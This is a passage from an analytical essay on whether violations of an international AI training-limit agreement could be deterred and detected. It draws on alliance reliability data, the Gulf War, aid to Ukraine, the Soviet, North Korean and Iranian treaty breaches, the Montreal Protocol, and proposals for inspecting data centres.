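| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | Apparently 1945–2003 | Defence pacts | 14% |

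A newer count, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, puts the rate at about two-thirds over two hundred years. It also finds lower reliability since 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but traces much of this to a few closely related cases. The decline may therefore reflect those wars more than how states behave in general.

The coding rules strongly affect the results for the recent period. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, a war tests an alliance only if it is fought between states and causes at least 500 battle deaths within a year, and an ally takes part only if it contributes 1,000 troops or suffers 100 battle deaths. By these rules, the United States has not honoured a single alliance commitment since 1945. Storm reviewed the American cases and found only five in which the United States had a duty to defend another state. Two come from the 1969 war between El Salvador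 and Honduras, when it had promised to defend both sides. Another is the 1958 crisis, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. The US Navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships and the islands held out, but the data record a broken promise because the United States did not enter the war. The United States also fought for South Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1991, although it had no defence treaty with either.

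There is also a selection effect, because states prefer to attack countries whose allies they expect to stay away, so wars test weak alliances more often than strong ones. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* reports that unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets. By Storm's count, war tested 53 per cent of the alliances active before 1945 but only 19 per cent of those active between 1945 and 2003, and NATO was among the untested ones.

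This effect can be large. Suppose that, if challenged, 80 of 100 alliances would each have a 90 per cent chance of holding and the other 20 would each have a 20 per cent chance. The average across all 100 would be 76 per cent. But if attackers challenged two of the strong alliances and ten of the weak ones, allies would be expected to honour only about 32 per cent of the promises tested.

The low figures are still relevant to an AI agreement, because a violator would choose its moment too, cheating when it thought the others were distracted, divided or short of money. They are a better guide than the higher figures to what would happen once a state had decided to break the agreement, though the higher figures better indicate how many states it would deter.

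Being a democracy makes less difference to a state's reliability as an ally than one might expect. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, attributes reliability mainly to a state's strategic position and its opportunities to back out. This is mildly good news for an agreement that would need China's help with enforcement.

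### Do public threats bind leaders?

If a government can't be trusted to respond to a violation, it can try to make backing down more painful for itself. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then retreats loses support at home, which he called an audience cost. A leader who expects this loss has a stronger reason to carry out the threat, and an opponent who knows this should take the threat more seriously.

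Most evidence for audience costs comes from surveys about imaginary crises, which usually show that people disapprove more of a leader who threatens and then retreats than of one who stays out from the start. But the threat can deter the other side only if it expects this disapproval. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader in a dispute over a US military base. Some read that the leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. These respondents were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think that the leader's own people approved than those who read that the leader had made no threat. The difference was about the same for democracies and dictatorships. Before respondents learned how the crisis ended, the threat also made them 22 to 24 points more likely to expect an attack.

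These respondents were ordinary people who had read a short text, and real leaders may pay attention to other things. Fearon used the Cuban missile crisis as one of his examples, since President Kennedy had committed himself on television. But Takei and colleagues cite two historical studies that found little sign that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, considered Kennedy's position at home.

Surveys suggest that a president who backs down from a threat can greatly reduce public disapproval by explaining why the threat no longer makes sense. This would be easy after an AI violation, because the president could say that the evidence was unclear, and few voters could judge whether that was true. A public threat to punish "any breach" would therefore bind a leader much less than a threat tied to an event that everyone can see, such as the expulsion of inspectors.

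A promise to stay out of a conflict seems to bind leaders even less than a commitment to fight. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a 2021 repeat of an earlier experiment. Participants punished leaders who abandoned a commitment to fight, but not leaders who joined a conflict after promising to stay out. So a violator can't rely much on a rival's promise not to respond.

### Troops as tripwires

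A government can also put its own soldiers where an attacker would have to kill them. Such a tripwire force is too small to stop an invasion, but the deaths are supposed to make it politically impossible for the soldiers' government to stay out. The economist Thomas Schelling's main example was the American garrison in West Berlin. About 12,000 Western troops could not have defended the city, but Schelling thought the prospect of their deaths was enough to hold back the Soviet army.

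*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) disputes the claim that small garrisons deter attack because their deaths would draw their country into war. Soviet and East German archives contain no sign of a plan to invade West Berlin, so the Western garrison there may have had nothing to deter. Deaths have also often failed to lead to a wider war. The United States withdrew from Beirut after the 1983 bombing and from Somalia after its losses in Mogadishu in 1993. In October 1941, German attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, and President Roosevelt did not retaliate.

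Survey experiments have produced similar results. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward, 2021) found that attacks on American troops abroad raised support for escalation only modestly, and more from a wish for revenge than from concern for the country's reputation. In survey results republished by the website Hot Air (2018), the presence of troops in the victim country raised support for intervention by about 3 points, whether there were a few thousand or tens of thousands, while an alliance treaty raised it by about 5 points.

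Reiter and Poast think troops deter when they can slow the attacker down. In March 1949 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South. He had asked how many American troops were there and was told up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000. By September the North Koreans put the number of American troops at 500 to 2,400. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, on the understanding that it would be over before the Americans could "come to their senses".

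This comparison is suggestive, but other things changed too. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the communists won the Chinese civil war soon afterwards. The outcome is perhaps more useful evidence. Deterrence failed even though the United States intervened within days, because Stalin had expected to win before intervention could make a difference.

Resident inspectors at a data centre would be an even weaker tripwire than soldiers, because a government can expel them without hurting anyone, leaving no deaths to avenge. If Reiter and Poast are right, inspectors who could delay a forbidden run, for instance by holding keys the chips need to work, would do more good than inspectors who could only report it.

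### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council demanded its withdrawal the same day and later authorised force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. The bombing began on 17 January, and the ground war lasted 100 hours at the end of February. The United States supplied about 540,000 troops, most of the coalition's total. Britain sent about 50,000 and Egypt about 35,000. Saudi Arabia, France and Syria contributed substantial forces. Fewer than 300 American service members died, about half of them in combat.

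The war cost the United States about $61 billion on top of its normal military spending. Other countries promised it about $54 billion of this:

| Country | Contribution to US costs | Rough share of a year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $16.8 billion | 14% |
| Kuwait | $16.0 billion | Two-thirds, before the invasion |
| Japan | $10.0 billion | 0.3% |
| Germany | $6.4 billion | 0.4% |
| United Arab Emirates | $4.1 billion | 8% |
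| South Korea | $0.4 billion | 0.1% |

The United States was left to pay about $7 billion, or 0.1 per cent of its annual output. Free riding was therefore not much of a problem, for several reasons. The states in most danger were very rich and could not defend themselves. Iraq and Kuwait together had about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves, and the Iraqi army was on the border of Saudi Arabia, which had another quarter. Washington had enough at stake to act even if others contributed little, and it could press those that held back. Japan and Germany relied on American protection, and the House of Representatives had voted to begin withdrawing troops from Japan unless it paid the full cost of keeping them there. The United States also cancelled about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt and cut off aid to Yemen, which had voted against the use of force.

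Circumstances were also unusually favourable for punishing Iraq. It had no nuclear weapons and no great power on its side, and nobody could dispute that it had invaded Kuwait. Even so, the US Senate approved the war by only 52 votes to 47. In February, the Soviet Union offered a late chance to settle, proposing that Iraq withdraw within three weeks and that sanctions then end. President Bush refused, probably because half a million troops were already in place and most of the money and effort the response required had already been spent.

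### Ukraine since 2022

No other government was willing to fight Russia for Ukraine, which had no alliance and faced a nuclear power, but many were willing to send money and weapons. Bomprezzi, Cherepinskiy and colleagues at the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, count €267 billion in aid allocated by the end of 2024. The United States then stopped announcing new aid after a €480 million package on 9 January 2025, according to the Kiel Institute's *European support for Ukraine continues steadily, US assistance stalls*.

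Europe replaced most of what was lost. According to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026), European military aid in 2025 was 67 per cent above its average for the previous three years, and financial and humanitarian aid was 59 per cent above. Total military aid from all donors still fell 13 per cent below the earlier average. Applying these increases to the earlier totals gives a rough figure for each donor:

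| Donor and period | Military aid | Financial and humanitarian aid |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2022–24 | €62 billion | €70 billion |
| United States, 2022–24 | €64 billion | €50 billion |
| Europe, 2025 (estimate) | €35 billion | €37 billion |
| United States, 2025 | €0.5 billion | None |

By the end of 2025, Europe had allocated about €200 billion in aid to Ukraine and the United States about €115 billion. According to the June edition of the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026), financial aid slowed in early 2026 because EU funding was late, but in March and April Germany allocated €4.2 billion in military aid and Britain €1.3 billion. In May and June, EU institutions allocated nearly €11 billion more, €4.3 billion of it military, mostly through a new loan financed by joint EU borrowing. The August edition adds that Europe still relies heavily on American weapons.

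Official totals can exaggerate what governments give. Germany reports €100 billion in aid to Ukraine, but the October edition of the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* counts only €41.7 billion of this as bilateral aid. Another €35.9 billion was spent inside Germany, largely on refugees, and €22 billion consists of future commitments. Some of the money also returns to the donor's own economy. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that much of the American money went to US factories and workers making weapons, which probably made the aid easier to pass.

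Relative to their economies, the large donors to Ukraine have paid little. American aid came to about 0.15 per cent of output a year while it lasted, and Germany's bilateral aid to about 0.2 per cent. Denmark and Estonia have each given more than 2 per cent of one year's output in total. This differs from the usual pattern of free riding, in which small countries leave the work to large ones. Countries near Russia give more because they expect to be attacked next, but distance does not fully explain the pattern, since Denmark has given a larger share than Poland despite being further from Russia. The burden is also becoming more concentrated. Euronews (2026) quotes a press release in which Christoph Trebesch, who leads the Kiel project, said that "a few countries are contributing more and more".

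Public support for aiding Ukraine has fallen, but less than one might expect after more than four years of war. In Eurobarometer surveys, the share of EU citizens who favour paying for weapons for Ukraine fell from about two-thirds in 2022 to just under 60 per cent in 2025. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who thought their country was giving Ukraine too much rose from 7 per cent in March 2022 to 31 per cent at the end of 2023, and from 9 to 48 per cent among Republicans.

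American aid to Ukraine stopped because a new president had other priorities, not because the public as a whole had turned against it. In March 2025, shortly after it stopped, 46 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the United States was not doing enough to help Ukraine, the highest share since the invasion. Aid had already stalled for months in the winter of 2023–24, when Republican leaders in the House would not hold a vote on a new package. A penalty that has to continue for years needs the support of whoever wins the next election, so a violator can wait for a government that will drop it.

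### Would anyone respond to an AI violation?

In both cases, the states that felt most directly threatened paid the largest share of their income. An AI violation might endanger everybody, but when a danger is spread evenly, each government has the same reason to wait for the others to respond. A breach by the United States or China would be an exception, because each is the natural state to punish the other. A breach by a smaller state would probably get a strong response only if one of the two powers felt threatened by it and the other did not protect the offender.

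The response to a violation by either of the two powers would look more like aid to Ukraine than the war over Kuwait, because both have nuclear weapons and can do serious economic harm to anyone who punishes them. Governments might accept losing a few tenths of a per cent of output a year for a long time, but they would be much less likely to accept the several per cent that a complete break in trade could cost.

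The evidence would also be harder to present. Anyone could see Iraqi tanks in Kuwait City, but a forbidden training run looks like any other work in a data centre, and part of the proof might come from spies whom a government would not want to expose. Even if others accepted that the run had happened, they might doubt that it was dangerous. With no victims to show on television, there would be little of the public anger that makes voters willing to accept hardship to punish a violator. A breach that followed an AI disaster would be easier to punish, because the public would already believe that AI could cause serious harm.

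Delay may be the most serious problem. The Gulf coalition was unusually willing and well funded, but its first air strikes still came five and a half months after the invasion of Kuwait. On the earlier figures, a large data centre could finish a training run a thousand times the MIRI limit in about four months.

A government that discovered a breach could respond quickly by dropping its own limits and letting its companies train whatever they liked. Those companies would welcome this, and it would need no coalition. Governments would probably respond this way but, as in Aarne and Petrie's model, this would not deter a state that expects to win the resulting race. To deter that state, others would have to choose a slower and more expensive penalty.

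If r for such a penalty were near 75 per cent, the best rate in the alliance data, and others detected nine violations in ten, the penalty would deter a state that could gain 50 per cent by cheating and stood to lose 0.3. Only a much harsher penalty would deter a state that could double its payoff. At the 41 per cent found for defence pacts, the penalty would deter neither state. Governments could raise r by deciding before any breach who will act, on what evidence, and who will pay. The Gulf coalition had to work all of this out after Kuwait had fallen.

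## What happened when earlier treaties were broken?

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought governments put too much effort into catching violators and too little into deciding what to do next. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. In January 1961 he asked, "After detection, what?", and warned that a violator may hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He was asking about r and S in the earlier formula, while other people were working on d.

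Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reviews Iklé's answers. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured government might let a breach pass to protect some larger policy. It could also rearm to restore the military balance that would have existed without the treaty. Iklé thought such "restorative" measures were a poor deterrent, since the cheat could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Being caught would leave the violator no worse off than if there had been no treaty, which is a loss for a state that valued the treaty but not for one that signed in order to cheat. Iklé therefore wanted injured states to arm so heavily that the violator ended up worse off than before. He doubted that their citizens would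 accept the higher military spending and greater risk of an arms race.

### Soviet germ weapons, and a Soviet radar

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and within about two years set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to expand its germ-weapons programme in secret. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

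In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation the next year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no outsider could visit the site to check. The Reagan administration then weakened the American case by accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as yellow rain, in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Roberts recounts that the administration's failure to prove this led many American allies to conclude that they could not rely on evidence from the United States.

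Solid proof came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The British and American governments complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev but imposed no penalty, probably because they wanted his help with arms reductions and German reunification. Russia admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed to a series of visits with the two countries, but the visits stalled a few years later, before outsiders had seen its main military laboratories. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme.

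The Soviet breach went on for more than fifteen years before others could prove it, and no punishment followed. The Soviet Union may not have gained much from the breach, since it spent heavily on weapons it never used in a war, but the treaty did not cause any losses it suffered.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, thinks such restraint is typical of the American government, which avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. One exception began in 1983, when American satellites spotted a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The United States eventually refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles until the radar came down. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it. Reaching that point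 took six years, but the radar was useless until it was finished, satellites could watch it throughout, and the Soviet government wanted the new treaty.

### North Korea

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. It told them it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but within months their chemical analysis of samples showed it had done so several times.

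When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council asked it to reconsider. The United States threatened sanctions and considered an attack, and in October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium plants and was to receive two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. Roberts notes that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, credited sanctions with helping to bring about the agreement. The freeze held for eight years and probably prevented dozens of bombs, but the agreement offered a violator better terms than most compliant states ever got.

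In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea five days after the test, about 14 years after the inspectors' discovery. The sanctions became severe only in 2016 and 2017, and North Korea's recorded exports to China fell by almost 90% in 2018.

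North Korea is much poorer than it might have been, but it has an estimated 50 warheads and the same family still rules it. Its leaders probably think they chose well, because foreign forces helped overthrow the governments of Iraq and Libya after they gave up their own programmes. North Korea also benefited from being far from many other NPT members. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members showed little interest in North Korea, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq, because neither group felt threatened.

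North Korea developed its nuclear industry while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then left the treaty and kept the industry. The MIRI draft would try to prevent the same thing from happening with AI by making a departing state surrender its chips.

### Iran and the snapback clause

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a more deliberate answer to Iklé. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, the process that makes it usable as reactor fuel or, at higher purity, in bombs. In return, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted sanctions. Western governments knew that Russia or China could veto new UN sanctions if Iran cheated, so they arranged for the old ones to return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

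The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) describes the procedure, which diplomats call snapback. A participant could notify the Security Council of what it believed was significant non-performance of the deal. The Council would then vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and the old sanctions would return unless it passed within 30 days. Any permanent member could veto the resolution, so Britain, France or the United States could restore the sanctions alone, and Russia and China could not stop it. The clause was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

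The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's limits. Iran openly exceeded those limits from July 2019 and ended the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021. The United States tried to trigger snapback, the clause for restoring UN sanctions, in August 2020, but the remaining participants replied that it had lost the right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany did not trigger snapback until 28 August 2025, six years after the first breach and 51 days before the clause expired. They may have feared that doing so would end Iran's remaining cooperation.

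The Soufan Center (2025) reports that the three governments demanded immediate access for inspectors and an account of Iran's enriched uranium. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay to give Iran time to meet such conditions, but did not get the nine votes they needed. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise missile development, according to Associated Press' *UN reimposes 'snapback' sanctions on Iran over nuclear programme* (2025). They probably added little to the damage from American sanctions, which had been cutting Iran's oil sales since 2018.

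Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the decision to restore UN sanctions on Iran, but not from blocking the work of carrying it out. Russia, China and Iran argue that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and so could not use the clause, which would mean that UN sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) describes both this view and the European one. Snapback also revived a panel of experts to report on violations, but the Council had to agree on its members by consensus and never did (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) adds that a Russian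 veto had ended UN monitoring of the North Korean sanctions in March 2024.

Using the clause may also have made Iran harder to inspect. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran had just agreed new inspection procedures with the IAEA and said it would suspend them once the sanctions returned. In November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". The agency cannot verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade and which it would normally check every month. It also does not know exactly where one undamaged or unfinished enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Iran has replied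 that it cannot discuss monitoring while under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

Iran is far worse off than it would have been if everyone had kept the deal. But most of its losses came from American sanctions, which began while Iran was complying, and from two rounds of war, and the deal provided for neither. The deal also gave Iran no way to penalise the United States for leaving, except a clause that Iran cites as permission to stop keeping its own promises.

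### Why joining the Montreal Protocol paid

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Because the ozone layer protects every country, countries were tempted to benefit without making cuts themselves. The protocol therefore bans its members from trading in these chemicals with countries that have not joined, unless those countries can show that they comply anyway. It also restricts imports of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

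The economist Scott Barrett argues that trade limits like these can change countries' incentives so that, instead of all preferring to stay out, each prefers to do what most others do. When few countries have joined, a new member loses trade with many outsiders, and a country loses little by staying out. Once most have joined, a country that stays out loses its markets and suppliers.

As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose there are 101 equal countries. Each loses 2 by complying, after counting the gains from its own cuts, and loses 0.05 for every country it can no longer trade with.

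| Other countries already in | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 70 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

With fewer than 70 members, each country does better outside and the agreement unravels, but once membership passes 70, each does better inside and the rest join. To keep the agreement from unravelling early on, the protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. From 1990, a fund also paid the extra costs of poorer members. Eventually every country joined, so members seldom had to enforce the ban.

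Barrett's argument also explains why outsiders believed members would carry out their threat to ban trade. A trade ban normally hurts both sides, which tempts governments to make exceptions. Here, members had their own reasons to enforce it, because if they had kept trading, factories could have moved to non-members, undoing the cuts and taking the members' business.

The Montreal Protocol has handled breaches by members fairly well. In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its exports and made aid depend on a plan to stop, and foreign grants helped it close its last plants by the end of 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan, which didn't need China's permission to sample the air, traced much of the rise to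 eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on the firms responsible, and global emissions soon fell back.

CFCs were also an easy case. Chemical companies developed substitutes at modest cost, and no country's security depended on CFCs. Barrett wrote in 1994 that the Montreal Protocol "may not have increased global net benefits substantially" compared with what countries would have done anyway.

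### Treaties that ask for little

That remark appears in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), as part of a reply to scholars who had found that states comply with most treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. Downs and colleagues argue that states choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance may only show that they avoid promises they would be tempted to break. Similarly, a school orchestra that stops rehearsing may still play few wrong notes because it has switched to easier pieces.

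They call a treaty deep if it requires states to depart a long way from what they would have done without it. Their example is a pact between two states that both start with tariffs of 100 per cent. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deterring cheating takes longer retaliation. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The retaliation has to take away at least as much as the violator gained, whether or not that matches the harm to the victim.

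Much of the record fits this pattern. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms treaty, would have allowed each side to increase its total weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Under the older world trade rules, the losing country could block a ruling against it, and members used authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member voted against it. Snapback reverses the vote in the same way.

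The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required more of its members than most arms agreements do, and they cheated. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and that a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. The paper also lists the giant battleship Yamato among the violations, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired.

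The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise, led by Abram and Antonia Chayes, think most breaches result from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that help works better than punishment. Russia's late exit from CFCs partly supports them. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40 per cent, is a harder case for Downs and colleagues, because it required deep cuts and had no provisions for enforcement. They answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may not have been much of a sacrifice. That may be true, but nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so almost any successful treaty could seem afterwards to have demanded little.

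Their warning still applies to AI, because a halt to frontier training would be one of the deepest commitments the United States and China had ever made. The good compliance record of ordinary treaties is therefore weak evidence that they would keep it.

### When inspection is a threat

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals don't simply agree to arms control, since an arms race costs both sides a great deal and good enough inspection could expose any cheating.

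In their model one state might arm and a rival might monitor it. Secret arming costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with a chance of τ. B is what the new weapons are worth compared with being punished, and V is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which the rival can use to reward compliance. With δ again as the discount factor, an agreement can deter secret arming when

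**δ × (λ + τ(1 − λ)) × V ≥ δ × λ × B − k.**

The left side is the reward a cheating state would lose, multiplied by its chance of getting caught. The right side is what it expects to gain by cheating. If inspection had no side effects, the states could raise τ as far as necessary and would always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was.

Inspectors who visit a base to look for forbidden missiles also learn how to attack it. Beyond some level of openness, the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose states comply only if cheating has at least a 60 per cent chance of being detected, but any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance of detecting it reveals enough to make an attack worthwhile. No level of inspection then meets both conditions, so the two sides keep arming.

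Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Iraq had largely disarmed, though it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and it still ended up worse off than most violators. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or aircraft, which would have needed inspectors to check.

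Their claim that perfect inspection always makes a deal possible assumes that the injured side can respond to a violation as fast as it could have without a deal. A state whose laboratories had lost staff and chips during a long AI pause might respond more slowly. Otherwise the theory fits AI well. A large data centre is easy to find, but an inspector who can tell what its chips are doing might also learn military secrets or steal a model. This trade-off can change, however. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) describes Vaynman's later argument that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between rivals possible.

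### What separated the violators that lost

| Breach | How others learned of it | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | A defector, after 15 years or more | Private complaints | No penalty |
| Soviet radar | Satellites, during construction | US held back a new treaty | Soviet Union gave up the radar after 6 years |
| North Korean plutonium | Inspectors' samples | Aid after 2 years, UN sanctions after 14 | Poor but nuclear-armed |
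| Iranian enrichment | Iran acted openly | UN sanctions after 6 years | Large losses, mostly from outside the deal |
| Russian CFCs | Russia announced it | Export limits and aid within about a year | Russia closed its plants after 5 years |
| Chinese firms' CFC-11 | Air samples, after about 6 years | Chinese crackdown within about a year | Emissions fell back |

Better detection alone would not have changed most of these results. Detecting the violation was the main obstacle in the Soviet germ-weapons case, but other governments knew about the North Korean and Iranian breaches for years before the UN imposed sanctions.

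What the violator needed from the others seems to have mattered more. Moscow wanted a new missile treaty, and Russia's chemical industry needed export markets and grants. The other side could withhold these with little harm to itself and restore them when the breach ended. North Korea needed little from the countries most willing to punish it, and China, its main trading partner, did not want it to collapse.

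Violators also gave up gains that were hard to keep. A half-built radar has no military value, and a closed CFC plant produces nothing. Plutonium, however, lasts for thousands of years, and after a successful test a government can use its bombs to deter the states that would punish it.

Automatic penalties helped less than their designers hoped. Snapback overcame two vetoes, but three governments still had to decide to use it, and they waited six years. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's trade limits applied to every non-member from a fixed date, so no government had to single out an offender.

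Six cases are too few to tell which of these features matters most, particularly because the treaties that were easiest to enforce were also the least burdensome to keep. A compute agreement would have some of the Montreal Protocol's advantages, since members could tolerate the losses from denying chips to outsiders as long as few countries make chips. But a state that had finished a forbidden model would be in a position more like North Korea's after its first nuclear test.

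## Could a violation be found before it pays off?

A penalty deters a state only if others find the violation while they can still do something about it. In the earlier sum, d was the chance that they find it in time. After a state breaks the limit, somebody must become suspicious, inspectors or spies find proof, governments decide how to respond, and the response take effect, all within the breakout time.

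Based on the earlier figures, a large data centre could finish a run far above the MIRI limit in about 120 days. If governments took 30 days to decide on a response and the response took another 30 days to work, they would need proof within 60 days of the breach.

The breakout time may be somewhat longer than the training run, because a state still has to turn a finished model into an advantage. But the end of the run is the safer deadline for detection, because a finished model is hard to get rid of. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training normally leaves many copies of a model on many chips. The largest freely available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

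Identifying suspicious sites is much easier than proving a violation. Suppose that 1,000 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts of power and one of them is secretly breaking the agreement. A screening method that flags 90 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of innocent sites would flag about ten innocent ones. Any flagged site would have only about an 8 per cent chance of being the violator, so someone would have to inspect the flagged sites to confirm a violation.

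Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes both numbers as political judgements, not technical ones. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

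### Inside known data centres

Checking a known data centre is the easier half of the problem, because inspectors only have to find out what its chips are doing. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that human inspectors could do this today. They propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips had run, but could not change anything. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own use.

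Such inspectors could check much more detailed rules than a FLOP limit. For example, they could examine the jobs using the most compute to see whether AI systems were designing their successors, or limit how long AI agents may work without supervision. They would also shorten the time between suspicion and proof, because they could open the relevant records the same day.

The obvious objection to inspection is that rivals would learn each other's secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies are so easy to spy on that inspection would reveal little more than governments can already steal. That may be true of commercial research, but it is less convincing for military work, where Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspectors learning how to attack fully applies. Choussat and Khoja also compare their inspectors to those who counted American and Russian warheads. But research projects are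 harder to interpret than warheads are to count, so two governments might read the same records and disagree about whether anyone had broken the rules.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more limited check called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its work, inspectors confirm that the register is accurate, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The lower the limit on runs, the more of the site's chip-hours inspectors must account for. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours a month, so inspectors would have to account for 99.6 per cent of those hours to rule out one such run. They could rule out a run a thousand times larger without checking anything, because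 the site could not finish it in a month.

Governments would prefer devices that do this accounting without showing inspectors the work itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider three kinds in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Security features built into a chip could log what it does, network taps could record the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure power use and show whether it fits the declared work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the data centre commits to its records in advance and inspectors then check a random sample of them on isolated computers.

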